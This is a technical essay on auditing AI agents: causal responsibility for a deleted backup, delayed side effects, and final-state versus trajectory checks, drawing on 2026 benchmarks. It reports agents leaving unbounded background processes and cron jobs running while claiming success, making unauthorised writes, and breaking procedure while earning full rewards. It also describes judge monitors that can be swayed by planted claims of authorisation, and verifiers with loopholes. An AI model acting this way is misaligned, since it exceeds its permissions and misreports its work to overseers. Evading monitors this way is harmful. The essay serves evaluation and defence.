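| The agent and the script delete the file at the same moment | Neither is a cause | Each is a cause | Each is part of a joint cause |
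| The agent deletes the file just before the script tries to | Neither is a cause | Only the agent's deletion is a cause | Only the agent's deletion is a cause |
| The agent writes a setting and another program obeys it | Each is a cause | Each is a cause | Each is a cause |

To get the result for the agent that acts first, the investigator describes the events with equations:

```
agent_removes  = agent_tries
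script_removes = script_tries and not agent_removes
file_gone      = agent_removes or script_removes
```

In the actual events, `agent_removes` is true and `script_removes` is false. If the agent hadn't tried to delete the file, and we hold `script_removes` at false, the file would still exist, so the agent's deletion was a cause. The same argument doesn't work for the script, because the agent would still have removed the file if the script hadn't tried.

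An engineer can often use the services' replies to distinguish the first two cases. If the script received "not found", the agent's deletion came first. If the service returns "ok" even for a missing file, the engineer needs the storage system's record of which deletion came first.

The result also depends on which variables the investigator includes. For the simultaneous deletions, the investigator could add variables recording whether the agent acted alone, the script acted alone, or both acted. Each deletion would then be a full cause under the 2015 definition as well. Halpern considers this reasonable because someone who includes these variables presumably cares how the loss came about. He also knows of no convincing way to prove that a definition of causation is correct, so he judges each by its usefulness and its results on examples. An auditor should therefore report the equations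 along with the verdict.

### Causing a change and being responsible for it

If "the agent removed" includes removals the agent caused through another program, the owner's claim is false, because nobody approved the removal of the 71-day-old backup. If the phrase covers only the agent's own deletions, the claim is true, but it gives the owner little protection against changes to the retention setting.

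People who agree on the causes may still disagree about responsibility. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change for the outcome to depend on that cause. When an election ends 11–0, five other votes would have to change before one voter could decide the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. For the simultaneous deletions, k is 1 and each actor's degree is 1/2. For the retention change, k is 0, so the agent's call and the retention job each have a degree of 1, which is possible because the degrees aren't shares of a total.

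Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility an actor should have expected given what it knew before acting. They note that legal arguments may depend on what the actor should have known. Suppose the manual was unclear, and a careful reader would have thought there was a 20% chance that the new retention period applied to existing backups. The degree of blame for losing the 71-day-old backup would be 0.2. If the manual had been clear that the job would delete older backups, the degree of blame would be 1. These definitions leave out the actor's intentions and alternatives, so they can't settle a moral question.

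In a position paper, Hu and colleagues propose assigning responsibility to the people and companies behind an agent's components. Under their proposal, a party is responsible if it contributed to a harm that it could reasonably have foreseen. Any remaining responsibility belongs to institutions that could have prevented the harm, for example through standards or monitoring. For the lost backup, the responsible parties might include the vendor that wrote the manual and the engineer who gave the agent access to `set_retention`. Someone would have to judge what each party should have foreseen.

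The company can prevent a repeat without settling these questions. The loss required both the agent's call and the retention job, so a change to either would have saved the backup. The engineer could require approval for `set_retention`, or require the owner's confirmation before the job removes backups under a newly shortened retention period.

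## Accounting for effects that appear after the episode ends

The retention job runs at night, hours after the agent has finished, so an engineer who inspects the server at the end of the episode will find every backup in place. To catch an effect like this, the engineer has to check what the agent's actions will cause later as well as what they have already changed.

### A correct verdict that misleads

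Suppose the agent shortens the retention period from 90 days to 60 at 10:00 on Monday. Two backups are between 60 and 90 days old, and nobody has approved removing them. The storage system records every removal, and a monitor checks the rule G(removed → O approved).

| Time | Event | Rule applied to the episode | Owner's claim, up to 10:00 on Tuesday |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday 10:00 | The agent changes the setting | holds so far | undecided |
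| Monday 10:05 | The episode ends | holds | undecided |
| Monday 10:06 | A check finds every backup | holds | undecided |
| Tuesday 02:00 | The job deletes two backups | holds | false |

The verdict at 10:06 is correct about the trace, where "always" means up to the last event, but wrong about the outcome, because the owner's claim covers the period until Tuesday morning. A more complete log wouldn't have helped, because the removal hadn't happened yet.

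But the engineer could have read the new setting. By *Cordon*'s definition of a commit point, the setting change committed at 10:00, during the episode, and the deletions committed at 02:00.

### What an agent can leave behind

| Left behind | Example | What triggers the late effect | What a check at 10:06 could find |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scheduled job or background process | A nightly command that empties a folder | The clock, or the process itself | The job or process |
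| Standing setting | The 60-day retention period | Another program reads it | The new value |
| Stored script | `tidy.sh` | A person or program runs it | The file |
| Saved agent memory | A note that old backups need no approval | A later session loads it | The note |
| Queued message | An email due out at 08:00 | The mail queue | The waiting email |
| Information for other people | A post claiming that Monday's backup is corrupt | A colleague believes it and deletes the backup | The post, but not the reaction |

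A request still in flight after a timeout can also take effect late. Even ordinary data can act as an instruction. In Zhang and colleagues' invoice example, the "success" reply to a payment update can allow reconciliation work to start, and the updated row remains after the process that wrote it ends.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports several of these late effects. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to break agents that ran around the clock with email, chat and shell access. The agents used OpenClaw, an open-source framework that lets an agent act without a new message in two ways. A "heartbeat" prompts the agent, every 30 minutes by default, to follow a checklist that the agent can edit. A cron job runs a task at a set time.

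In one test, a researcher who didn't own the agent asked it to record the time of its last check in the heartbeat file and monitor the file for staleness. The agent started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported "Setup Complete!" When the researcher asked about doing the same for ten files, the agent correctly predicted wasted resources and processes that would be hard to stop, but it left both scripts running. In another test, two agents told to reply to each other did so for at least nine days, and one created a cron job to check for messages indefinitely.

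One agent in the study published an account of an incident on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The next day, the researchers learned that an agent outside the study had put the first agent on a list of "arrests" for credential theft. Inspecting the first agent's server would not have revealed this.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, so their cases can't be used to estimate how often they do. Bugs also often kept scheduled tasks from running, so a working scheduler might have produced more late effects.

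### Checking a standing instruction at once

The setting, the cron job and the memory note are all standing instructions to a program or a later session. The harness can treat creating one as an effect and check it immediately. For the retention change, it would hold the `set_retention` call, show the owner the two backups that the next job would delete, and ask for approval. If the owner refused, the setting would stay at 90 days.

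This works only if the harness recognises the instruction. An agent with a shell can create a cron job without using a scheduling tool, and a memory note may look like any other edit to a text file. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the command-line coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. In all three, text the agent saved in a memory file reappeared in the model's input at the next session. A note in the user-level memory file loaded in every project. A copy of the text remained in the session's transcript even after the file was deleted.

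An approval can also go out of date. If a nightly job that runs `tidy.sh` is approved on Monday and another session edits the script on Thursday, the approval no longer matches what the job does. The harness can store a fingerprint of the script with the approval and block the job if the script has changed. Permission may lapse even if the script stays the same. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, notes that an action authorised last week may no longer be permitted today. The harness should therefore check permission again when the job starts.

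Resuming an old session can also restore a scheduled task, as it did when Li and colleagues tested Claude Code. The task didn't fire in the non-interactive mode they used, so the test shows that the instruction persisted, but not that it would have caused an effect. They recommend that an agent ask again about any schedules it restores.

### Keeping a list of pending effects

At the end of an episode, the harness could report a list like this along with the agent's answer:

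| Pending effect | Owner | Trigger | Expiry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove backups more than 60 days old | Backup administrator | 02:00 every night | None; review in 30 days |
| Email staff about the new setting | Agent's user | 08:00 on Tuesday | Once sent |
| Empty `/logs` with `tidy.sh` | Agent's user | Someone runs the script | Delete the script in 7 days |
| Apply the memory note about old backups | Agent's user | The next session loads it | End of the project |

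The owner is the person who can cancel the effect and has to answer for it. An instruction with an expiry date stops working unless someone renews it, so expiry dates would have stopped the endless scripts in *Agents of Chaos*.

*Springdrift* (2026) describes a runtime for long-running agents that could supply part of this list. Its agent creates named jobs through a scheduler and can inspect them. The scheduler sends a notification when a job starts, completes or fails. By default, it allows 20 autonomous cycles and 500,000 tokens an hour, then skips jobs until the limit resets. These limits prevent runaway activity, but an agent could still delete every backup in a single cycle.

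A scheduler's list omits any job that the agent creates elsewhere, and it can drop a job that is still running. In tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Code's stop command reported success and removed the task from its table, but the process kept running. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), deleting a scheduled task in the desktop app leaves its prompt file on disk. The engineer should therefore compare the list with the machine's own schedules, processes and files.

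When a pending effect occurs, the engineer can match it to the original call if the backup service copied the call's identifier into the removal record. The engineer still gets no warning before the deletion, and a colleague who reacts to a post won't attach an identifier to whatever they do.

### Setting a deadline and choosing when to check

Metric temporal logic, which Ron Koymans introduced in 1990, adds time limits to temporal operators. G≤24h φ means that φ is true at every moment in the next 24 hours. The engineer could use it to extend the backup rule past the end of the episode:

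G(set_retention → G≤24h(removed → O approved))

A monitor that keeps running after the agent stops would report a violation at 02:00. But the rule doesn't cover anything that happens after its deadline. If the company's oldest backup were only 45 days old, the job would delete nothing for about two weeks, so the rule would still hold on Tuesday morning.

The company could instead repeat the inventory check once, after the job should have finished. The earliest safe time is

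trigger time + longest start delay + longest running time + listing lag.

If the job is scheduled for 02:00, can start 10 minutes late and can run for 20 minutes, and the listing can be 3 minutes out of date, the engineer should check no earlier than 02:33. The listing delay is easy to forget. In Li's LIMBO sandbox, a new post on one simulated social network could take up to three minutes to appear in the listing.

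Some start delays are much longer. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* explains that desktop tasks run only while the app is open and the computer is awake. After the computer wakes, the app runs only the most recent task run missed in the past seven days, so a 9:00 task can run at 23:00. The engineer should confirm that the job ran before trusting a clean inventory. If the job did not run, as happened with many in *Agents of Chaos*, the backups may disappear when someone repairs the scheduler.

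Repeating the check every day would reveal the loss, but with a delay. *Engagement Process* (2026) describes the same problem in a simulated task where a controller tutors a pupil while food cooks. If the controller checks the food at fixed intervals, a "ready" signal just after one check goes unnoticed until the next. A daily backup check at 10:06 would find the 02:00 deletions eight hours late. If the storage system offers notifications, one could arrive within seconds.

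The harness should also determine when a deadline has passed, because an agent may rely on a false clock. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the agents accepted a false time from a tool in all 15 runs. A false date in a note did not change their actions in any of 30 runs, because they checked the system clock.

### Running the clock forward

The engineer can also run the retention job early, on a disconnected copy of the server with its clock set to 02:00. This could reveal the two deletions by 10:15 on Monday, while there is still time to restore the 90-day setting. Simulating several weeks on the copy would reveal the later loss of the 45-day-old backup. But the copy can't show what the storage provider's own jobs will do, what new data will arrive or how people will react.

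*ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated clock to test agents over several weeks of recorded news, market prices and social media. The clock advanced only when the agent waited, and the agent could retrieve only information available by the simulated time. In one version, agents could list, create, update and delete their own scheduled triggers.

In one run, an agent using a Claude Haiku model worked normally on a daily news digest for a week, then slept for three weeks and tried to deliver the remaining digests on the last day. A seven-day test would have missed this failure. Another agent woke at every trigger but did nothing.

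Jin and colleagues ran each configuration three to six times, on one to three episodes per task. In every task, scores varied most between repeated runs of the same configuration, so a single simulated run is weak evidence. Their recorded world evolves the same way whatever the agent does, so the tests measure whether agents act at the right time but provide little evidence about the later consequences of their actions.

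### Predicting what a stored program will do

An engineer who finds `tidy.sh` could analyse it instead of waiting for it to run. This works for many simple scripts, but no program can correctly predict what every script will do.

Suppose a program, `predict`, could always determine whether a script would ever delete Monday's backup. For any calculation P that deletes nothing, we could write a script that runs P and then deletes the backup. This script deletes the backup if and only if P finishes, so `predict` could determine whether any calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for all calculations, so `predict` cannot exist.

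A deadline makes the problem easier. To find out whether the script will delete the backup within 24 hours, the engineer can run it on a copy of the server for that long. The result applies to the real server only if the script receives the same inputs there, and a script that downloads its commands at 02:00 may not. If stored scripts run under an account that can't delete backups, the engineer doesn't need to predict whether they will try.

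### Limited evidence about recovery

If a late effect gets past these checks, the company has to reverse both the effect and the instruction that caused it. Restoring the 90-day setting on Tuesday won't bring back the two deleted backups, and if the company restores the backups without changing the setting, the job will delete them again the next night.

Research has paid little attention to this kind of repair. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues classified, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, but only 27 exposed a rollback mechanism. They found none that scored the rollback of a tool's side effects after the authority for those effects had lapsed. These figures describe a selection of research, so they don't show how many deployed products can recover.

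*Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) studied 50 agent systems and collected 128 public reports of recovery mechanisms in real runs. In one report, a user of the coding agent Kilo Code found that its "revert" command undid the main agent's edits but not its sub-agents' edits. People may be more likely to post about a failed recovery than a successful one, so these reports can't be used to calculate a reliable failure rate. None of the studies discussed here measures how often ordinary agents leave behind an instruction that later causes harm.

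### How far ahead a claim can extend

For a one-off job, a claim about consequences can reasonably extend until the job finishes or expires. A setting with no expiry, such as the 60-day limit on backups, has no such end point because it will also apply to backups the company hasn't made yet. The engineer can still choose a deadline long enough for the setting to have its first effect, which would be one night if some backups are already over the limit, or a little over two weeks if the oldest is 45 days old. After that, someone has to check again to renew the claim.

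Other people's reactions are harder to account for. If the agent emails a colleague asking them to delete a backup, the deletion should go on the list of pending effects because it is the purpose of the email. If the agent only posts that the backup looks corrupt, a colleague might delete it within an hour, or months later and partly for other reasons. The engineer can check whether the post is accurate and who received it, but can't list everything its readers might do. Even if a check finds that the backup was deleted, the deletion may cause no harm until someone needs the backup.

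For the retention change, an accurate report at 10:06 on Monday would read: "No backup has disappeared since 10:00. The retention period is now 60 days. Unless someone changes it back, the job will delete two backups at 02:00."

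## Checking the final state, the trajectory or both

The engineer only had to read the server's files and settings at 10:06 to write that report. This is a final-state check, and it wouldn't show whether the agent had asked the owner before changing the retention period. For that, the engineer needs the trajectory, which is the trace and the agent's messages. People who score finished runs in benchmarks and companies have to decide which of the two to use.

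### What each check can miss

A final-state check compares the environment at the end of a run with the result the task should produce, so it accepts any route to the goal. If the task is to delete Monday's backup, an agent passes whether it called `delete_backup` or used `rm`. A trajectory check that requires a call to `delete_backup` would fail the agent that used `rm`.

The table gives a small example of each kind of miss.

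| What the agent does | Final-state check | Trajectory check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deletes the staff contact list by mistake, then restores it | Passes, because the list is back | Finds both calls |
| Opens a file of salaries while looking for old logs | Passes, because reading changed nothing | Finds the read |
| Sends a customer's phone number to a stranger | Passes, because the customer database is the same | Finds the message |
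| Turns off the firewall, when the check covers only the backups | Passes, because the firewall is outside the snapshot | Finds the call |
| Calls a tool that returns "ok" but also deletes a second file | Finds the missing file | Passes, because the result mentions only one file |

*ScopeBench* (2026) measures how often agents break the limits of an assignment without leaving evidence in their finished work. It hides a code that an agent can reach only by breaking those limits, and a program then looks for the code in the finished work. A language model that read the full trajectories flagged as violations 331 runs that the program had missed. In 46 of them, the code appeared in a tool result, which proves a violation, but the agent never put it in its work. The other 285 depend on the model's judgement.

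A state check can also miss information that an agent sends. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) scores each trial by comparing the database before and after. The researchers also planned to measure whether agents leaked protected rows in their output, but they never added this to the scoring program. The comparison can't detect these leaks, because copying a row into a message doesn't change the database.

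A trajectory check can also count a request as a change, as the backup rule did with the refused deletion. In a test described in *AgentEval* (2026), an agent's request named the wrong person as the one resolving a case. The environment refused the request and the state did not change, so a final-state check would miss the attempt.

### How τ-bench and AppWorld score the final state

In τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark mentioned earlier, a run earns a reward of 1 or 0. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, define it as

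r = r_action × r_output

where r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one, and r_output is 1 if the agent's replies contain all the required information. One simulated customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but prefers whatever saves the most money if only one is possible. To pass, the agent must return the bottle to the right credit card, change nothing else in the database, and mention the amounts 54.04 and 41.64.

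Checking the final state works only if each task has a single correct final database. Yao and colleagues revised each customer's instructions until they found no ambiguity, using more than 40 trial runs for each retail task. They also acknowledged that a reward of 1 may not mean the agent succeeded, since it could issue a return without the confirmation the shop's policy requires.

Later work suggests that such violations are common. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had earned a perfect reward on τ²-bench. Its automatic checker found at least one procedural violation in 48 of them (83%). τ²-bench can also check for particular actions or messages, but most tasks leave these checks out of the main reward (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, *A Matter of TASTE*, 2026).

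Checking the agent's messages as well as the database changes some results. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (Hsu and Lu, 2026) adapted 18 τ-bench tasks and used a language model to judge what the agent said in 252 of the trials. In ten of these, the database was correct but the run failed because of the agent's messages.

AppWorld, the 2024 benchmark of simulated apps, tests for unintended changes by checking which database tables changed, so an agent that completes the task can still fail for altering an unrelated table. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) tested these checks by adding one unwanted change to otherwise correct runs.

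In one task, the agent has to request money from three coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. Abrich repeated the last request, so one coworker received two. The tests check that nobody edited or deleted existing requests, and they use the recipient to match each new request to an expected share. The duplicate matches the same share as the original, and no test counts the requests, so the run passed.

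Repeating the last write changed the data in five of 16 task templates. The tests rejected the repeat in three of these and accepted it in two. When Abrich added a count to the tests for those two, the tests rejected every duplicate and still accepted every correct run. Abrich wrote the edits after reading the tests, so these results don't show how often real agents benefit from the gap in the tests. But in 29 failed runs in AppWorld's own baseline data, the agent made the same payment request twice, so agents do make this mistake.

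τ²-bench has a similar gap. According to *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026), an earlier paper on a system called Rubicon showed that its scorer accepts a duplicated refund.

Abrich found a different problem in WorkArena, a benchmark in which agents fill in forms in a web browser. A script on the page sets a flag if the agent changes a field the task didn't mention. Submitting the form loads a new page, which can erase the flag. When the scoring program ran once, after submission, it passed all 36 valid runs in which Abrich had filled in an extra field. The saved form still contained the extra value, but the program checked only the fields the task had named.

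Designers can widen a final-state check or add checks along the way. *STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) takes a snapshot of files, calendars, email, reminders and notes. According to *From Evidence to Action* (2026), ToolSandbox scores intermediate states and their order. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) checks the agent's replies, its actions and the resulting state. For four of the systems it tested, scoring the replies alone would have overstated success by 10.5 to 11 percentage points.

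### Checking whether each write was authorised

A benchmark can also list what the agent may change and compare every write with the list. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does this with SABench, a set of 201 office tasks that use simulated email, calendar and ticket tools. A program extracts the successful writes from the trace, replays them on the initial data and checks whether the result meets the goal. It then calculates:

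unauthorised writes = writes in the trace \ (listed writes ∪ bookkeeping writes)

The only bookkeeping write it allows is marking an email as read when the agent also does something else with that email, such as replying.

In one task, the user asked the agent to respond to a client's complaint about a technical fault. Four of the eleven models replied to the client and then added a comment to a linked support ticket. They met the goal, but nobody had asked for the comment.

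| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Runs that met the goal | 89.2% |
| Runs with an unauthorised write | 15.2% |
| Successful runs with an unauthorised write | 12.8% |
| Successful runs with an unauthorised write, excluding ambiguous tasks | 4.1% |

The 4.1% (60 of 1,477 successful runs) is a better measure of how often an agent meets the goal but also makes an unauthorised write, because it excludes the 45 ambiguous tasks. In those tasks, the agent should ask a question before writing anything, but the program counts the goal as met whatever the agent does. An agent that guesses therefore adds to the 12.8% without having completed anything.

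Models with similar success rates differed widely in how often they made unauthorised writes. DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal in 87.6% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 88.1%, but 23.9% of DeepSeek's runs contained an unauthorised write, compared with 7.5% of GPT-5.4's. Each model attempted each task only once.

People don't always agree about what a request authorises. Three annotators judged 106 writes without knowing the program's verdicts, and reached no clear majority on 28. The program agreed with the majority on 72 of the other 78. If only writes visible outside the workplace counted, the overall rate would fall from 15.2% to 7.6%. The benchmark also measures permission rather than harm, so it may count an extra comment on a ticket as unauthorised even if the comment is welcome.

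SABench can rely on the trace because its tools are simulated and a replay reproduces everything they do. On the backup server, replaying `run_shell("tidy.sh")` would require the script and every file it read. Unlike EffectMatch, the formula ignores repeats, so a second identical reply to the client would not count as an unauthorised write.

Recording both measures helps engineers test safeguards. When researchers told three models to ask before any external write or any write to something the user hadn't named, runs with unauthorised writes fell by 52% to 71%, while the share of runs that met the goal fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. Checking only the goal would have shown the drop in successful runs but not the drop in unauthorised writes.

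### Giving judges different evidence

A language model acting as a judge can look for harms that nobody listed in advance. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) compared two such judges in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*. The trajectory judge received the task, the tool calls and the agent's final message. The state judge received read-only tools for inspecting the environment but no trajectory. Both used the same model and the same definition of harm.

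They judged runs from three collections: attacks on a file system, attacks through a web browser, and OS-Harm, a benchmark of agents that operate a computer. In 127 harmful runs, both judges gave a verdict:

| | State judge caught the harm | State judge missed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trajectory judge caught the harm | 66 | 10 |
| Trajectory judge missed it | 33 | 18 |

The trajectory judge caught 60% of the harms and the state judge caught 78%. Counting a run as harmful if either judge flagged it raised this to 86%. These totals depend on the mix of runs, because the state judge did much better than the trajectory judge in the browser and slightly worse on OS-Harm. The last column shows the results for one judge given both the trajectory and the final state.

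| Collection | Harmful runs | Trajectory judge | State judge | Union | Single judge with both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| File system | 44 | 68% | 89% | 93% | 91% |
| Browser | 22 | 23% | 95% | 95% | 91% |
| OS-Harm | 61 | 67% | 64% | 77% | 69% |

The state judge caught harms that looked routine in the trajectory. In one browser run, the agent replaced the user's saved payment card with a decoy. The trajectory recorded that the agent had saved a card, but not that it was the wrong one.

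Eight of the ten harms that only the trajectory judge caught were in OS-Harm. In these runs, the agent complied with a harmful instruction but didn't change the environment. An attacker had planted the instruction in three of them. The state judge also missed a deletion in the file-system runs because it had no earlier snapshot and couldn't distinguish a deleted file from one that had never existed. In another run, it checked the state before a delayed effect had occurred.

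The OS-Harm results are a less direct comparison of the two sources. People labelled those runs by reading the trajectories, which may favour the trajectory judge. The state judge inspected recordings of the screen at each step, so it could find some changes that the agent later undid, which a judge with access only to the final state could not find.

Setia and colleagues also tested the fixed checks that came with the file-system tasks. After they varied the attacks, for instance by copying a stolen file to a different folder, those checks caught only 8 of the 44 harms. They had chosen variations that the checks were likely to miss, so this isn't a typical detection rate. But it shows that a final-state check may accept any route to a goal and still detect a harm only where its author expected it.

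### Why one judge with both sources did worse than the union

A single judge with both the trajectory and the inspection tools could in principle have found everything that the separate judges found, but it investigated less. On the 150 OS-Harm runs, it made an average of 12.6 tool calls, compared with 24.1 for the state judge. Counting only calls that gathered evidence, the averages were 7.4 and 18.5.

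Setia and colleagues conclude that a judge stops investigating once it has an account of what happened. In one browser run, the state judge found the harm, but the single judge read the trajectory and reported none. However, the single judge may have made fewer calls because the trajectory already contained some of the information it needed, and the study doesn't show that more calls would have revealed the missed harms.

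The evidence that the single judge catches less is weaker than the evidence that it investigates less. It caught one or two fewer runs than the union in the file-system and browser collections. The paper's abstract reports that the single judge missed more harms than the state judge, but that was true only in the browser collection. On OS-Harm, the single judge caught 69% and the state judge caught 64%.

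The union raises more false alarms than either judge alone. Of 86 harmless OS-Harm runs, the trajectory judge flagged 6, the state judge 14 and the union 15. At these rates, if 10 of 1,000 runs were harmful, the trajectory judge would catch about 7 of them and raise about 69 false alarms. The union would catch about 8 and raise about 173. That many false alarms might be acceptable when testing an agent before release, but could overwhelm the staff who review everyday use. The state judge also gave no verdict on 26 of the 75 browser runs.

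A company could instead have people review only the runs on which the judges disagree. On OS-Harm, the judges disagreed on 24 of 147 runs. When they agreed, they were wrong 15% of the time. Both found no harm in 14 harmful runs, so people reviewing only the disagreements would have missed those.

### How a claim of authorisation may sway a judge

The trajectory judge also reads text written by the agent or by whoever wrote the prompt. To test whether this matters, Setia and colleagues had an agent copy a user's files to a folder for stolen data. They varied the instructions but kept the harmful command and its result the same in all 30 runs.

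When the instructions included a request for a short confirmation that the agent had complied, the trajectory judge caught the harm in 4 of 6 runs. With an added introduction stating that the work was in a secure lab and that every instruction was authorised, it caught the harm in 1 of 6. The state judge caught it in all 6 runs with every version of the instructions.

With so few runs, the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.24). The judge's explanations support the same conclusion, though. In 27 of its 31 misses in the file-system and browser collections, it mentioned authorisation, instructions, routine work or a similar reason. Setia and colleagues counted these with a keyword search and hadn't checked them by hand. Mentions that the environment was authorised were about as common when the judge correctly reported harm.

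If the effect is real, an attacker who can write the prompt could make a harmful run look acceptable without changing what the agent does. But the judge still has to consider permission, because an approved deletion and an unapproved one leave the same files on the backup server. It therefore needs a record of approvals that neither the agent nor the prompt's author can write to.

The study used one agent model for each collection and did not repeat the judgements to check whether the verdicts were stable. One label may also be wrong. In a file-system run counted as caught only by the trajectory judge, the harmful network entries may have been there before the agent started.

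### Choosing checks for a claim

The engineer should start with the claim and choose the evidence that could show it to be false.

| Type of claim | Example | Evidence to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A condition at the end | Tuesday's backup exists at 10:00 | The final state |
| Nothing else changed | Only the retention setting is different | Snapshots from before and after, covering everything the agent could change and counting new records |
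| Each change had permission | The agent changed only what the owner approved | Recorded changes, compared with a separate record of approvals |
| The agent followed a procedure | It asked before deleting | The trajectory |
| The agent didn't attempt something | It never tried to delete a backup | The trajectory, including refused calls and the contents of scripts |
| Information stayed private | It sent no customer data outside | Records of reads and outgoing messages |
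| Something never happened, even briefly | The customer was never charged twice | An effect ledger |
| No harm of any kind | The run was safe | Separate judges for the trajectory and the state, with people reviewing disagreements |

An effect ledger, the environment's own list of committed effects, is necessary when a later action may have compensated for an error. Suppose a client library silently repeats an agent's $50 charge after a timeout, so the customer pays twice. That night, the payment service's correction job refunds one payment. The final balance is then correct and the agent's recorded tool calls include only one charge, but the ledger lists both charges and the refund.

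| Evidence | What it contains |
| --- | --- |
| Final balance | The customer has paid $50 |
| Agent's trace | One successful charge |
| Effect ledger | Charge of $50, charge of $50, refund of $50 |

This run would pass both a balance check and a trace check. The balance is enough to confirm that the customer has paid $50 in total. But the engineer needs the ledger to check whether the customer was ever overcharged, because the customer was $50 short for several hours and another payment might have failed in that time.

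A similar problem affects comparisons between agents. *UndoBench* (2026) points out that a benchmark that inspects only the final answer may pass an agent that blindly repeats an action and fail one that stops safely.

Before relying on a check, the engineer should test it on runs with planted errors, as Abrich did with AppWorld. The engineer should take a correct run, add one unwanted change, confirm separately that the change took effect, and see whether the check rejects the run. The engineer should also complete the task by an unusual but acceptable route and confirm that the check accepts it.

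For the backups, a tester could plant an error by deleting a test backup without approval and restoring it before the next inventory. If the check still passes, it can support the claim that the backup exists at 10:00, but not that nobody had deleted it.
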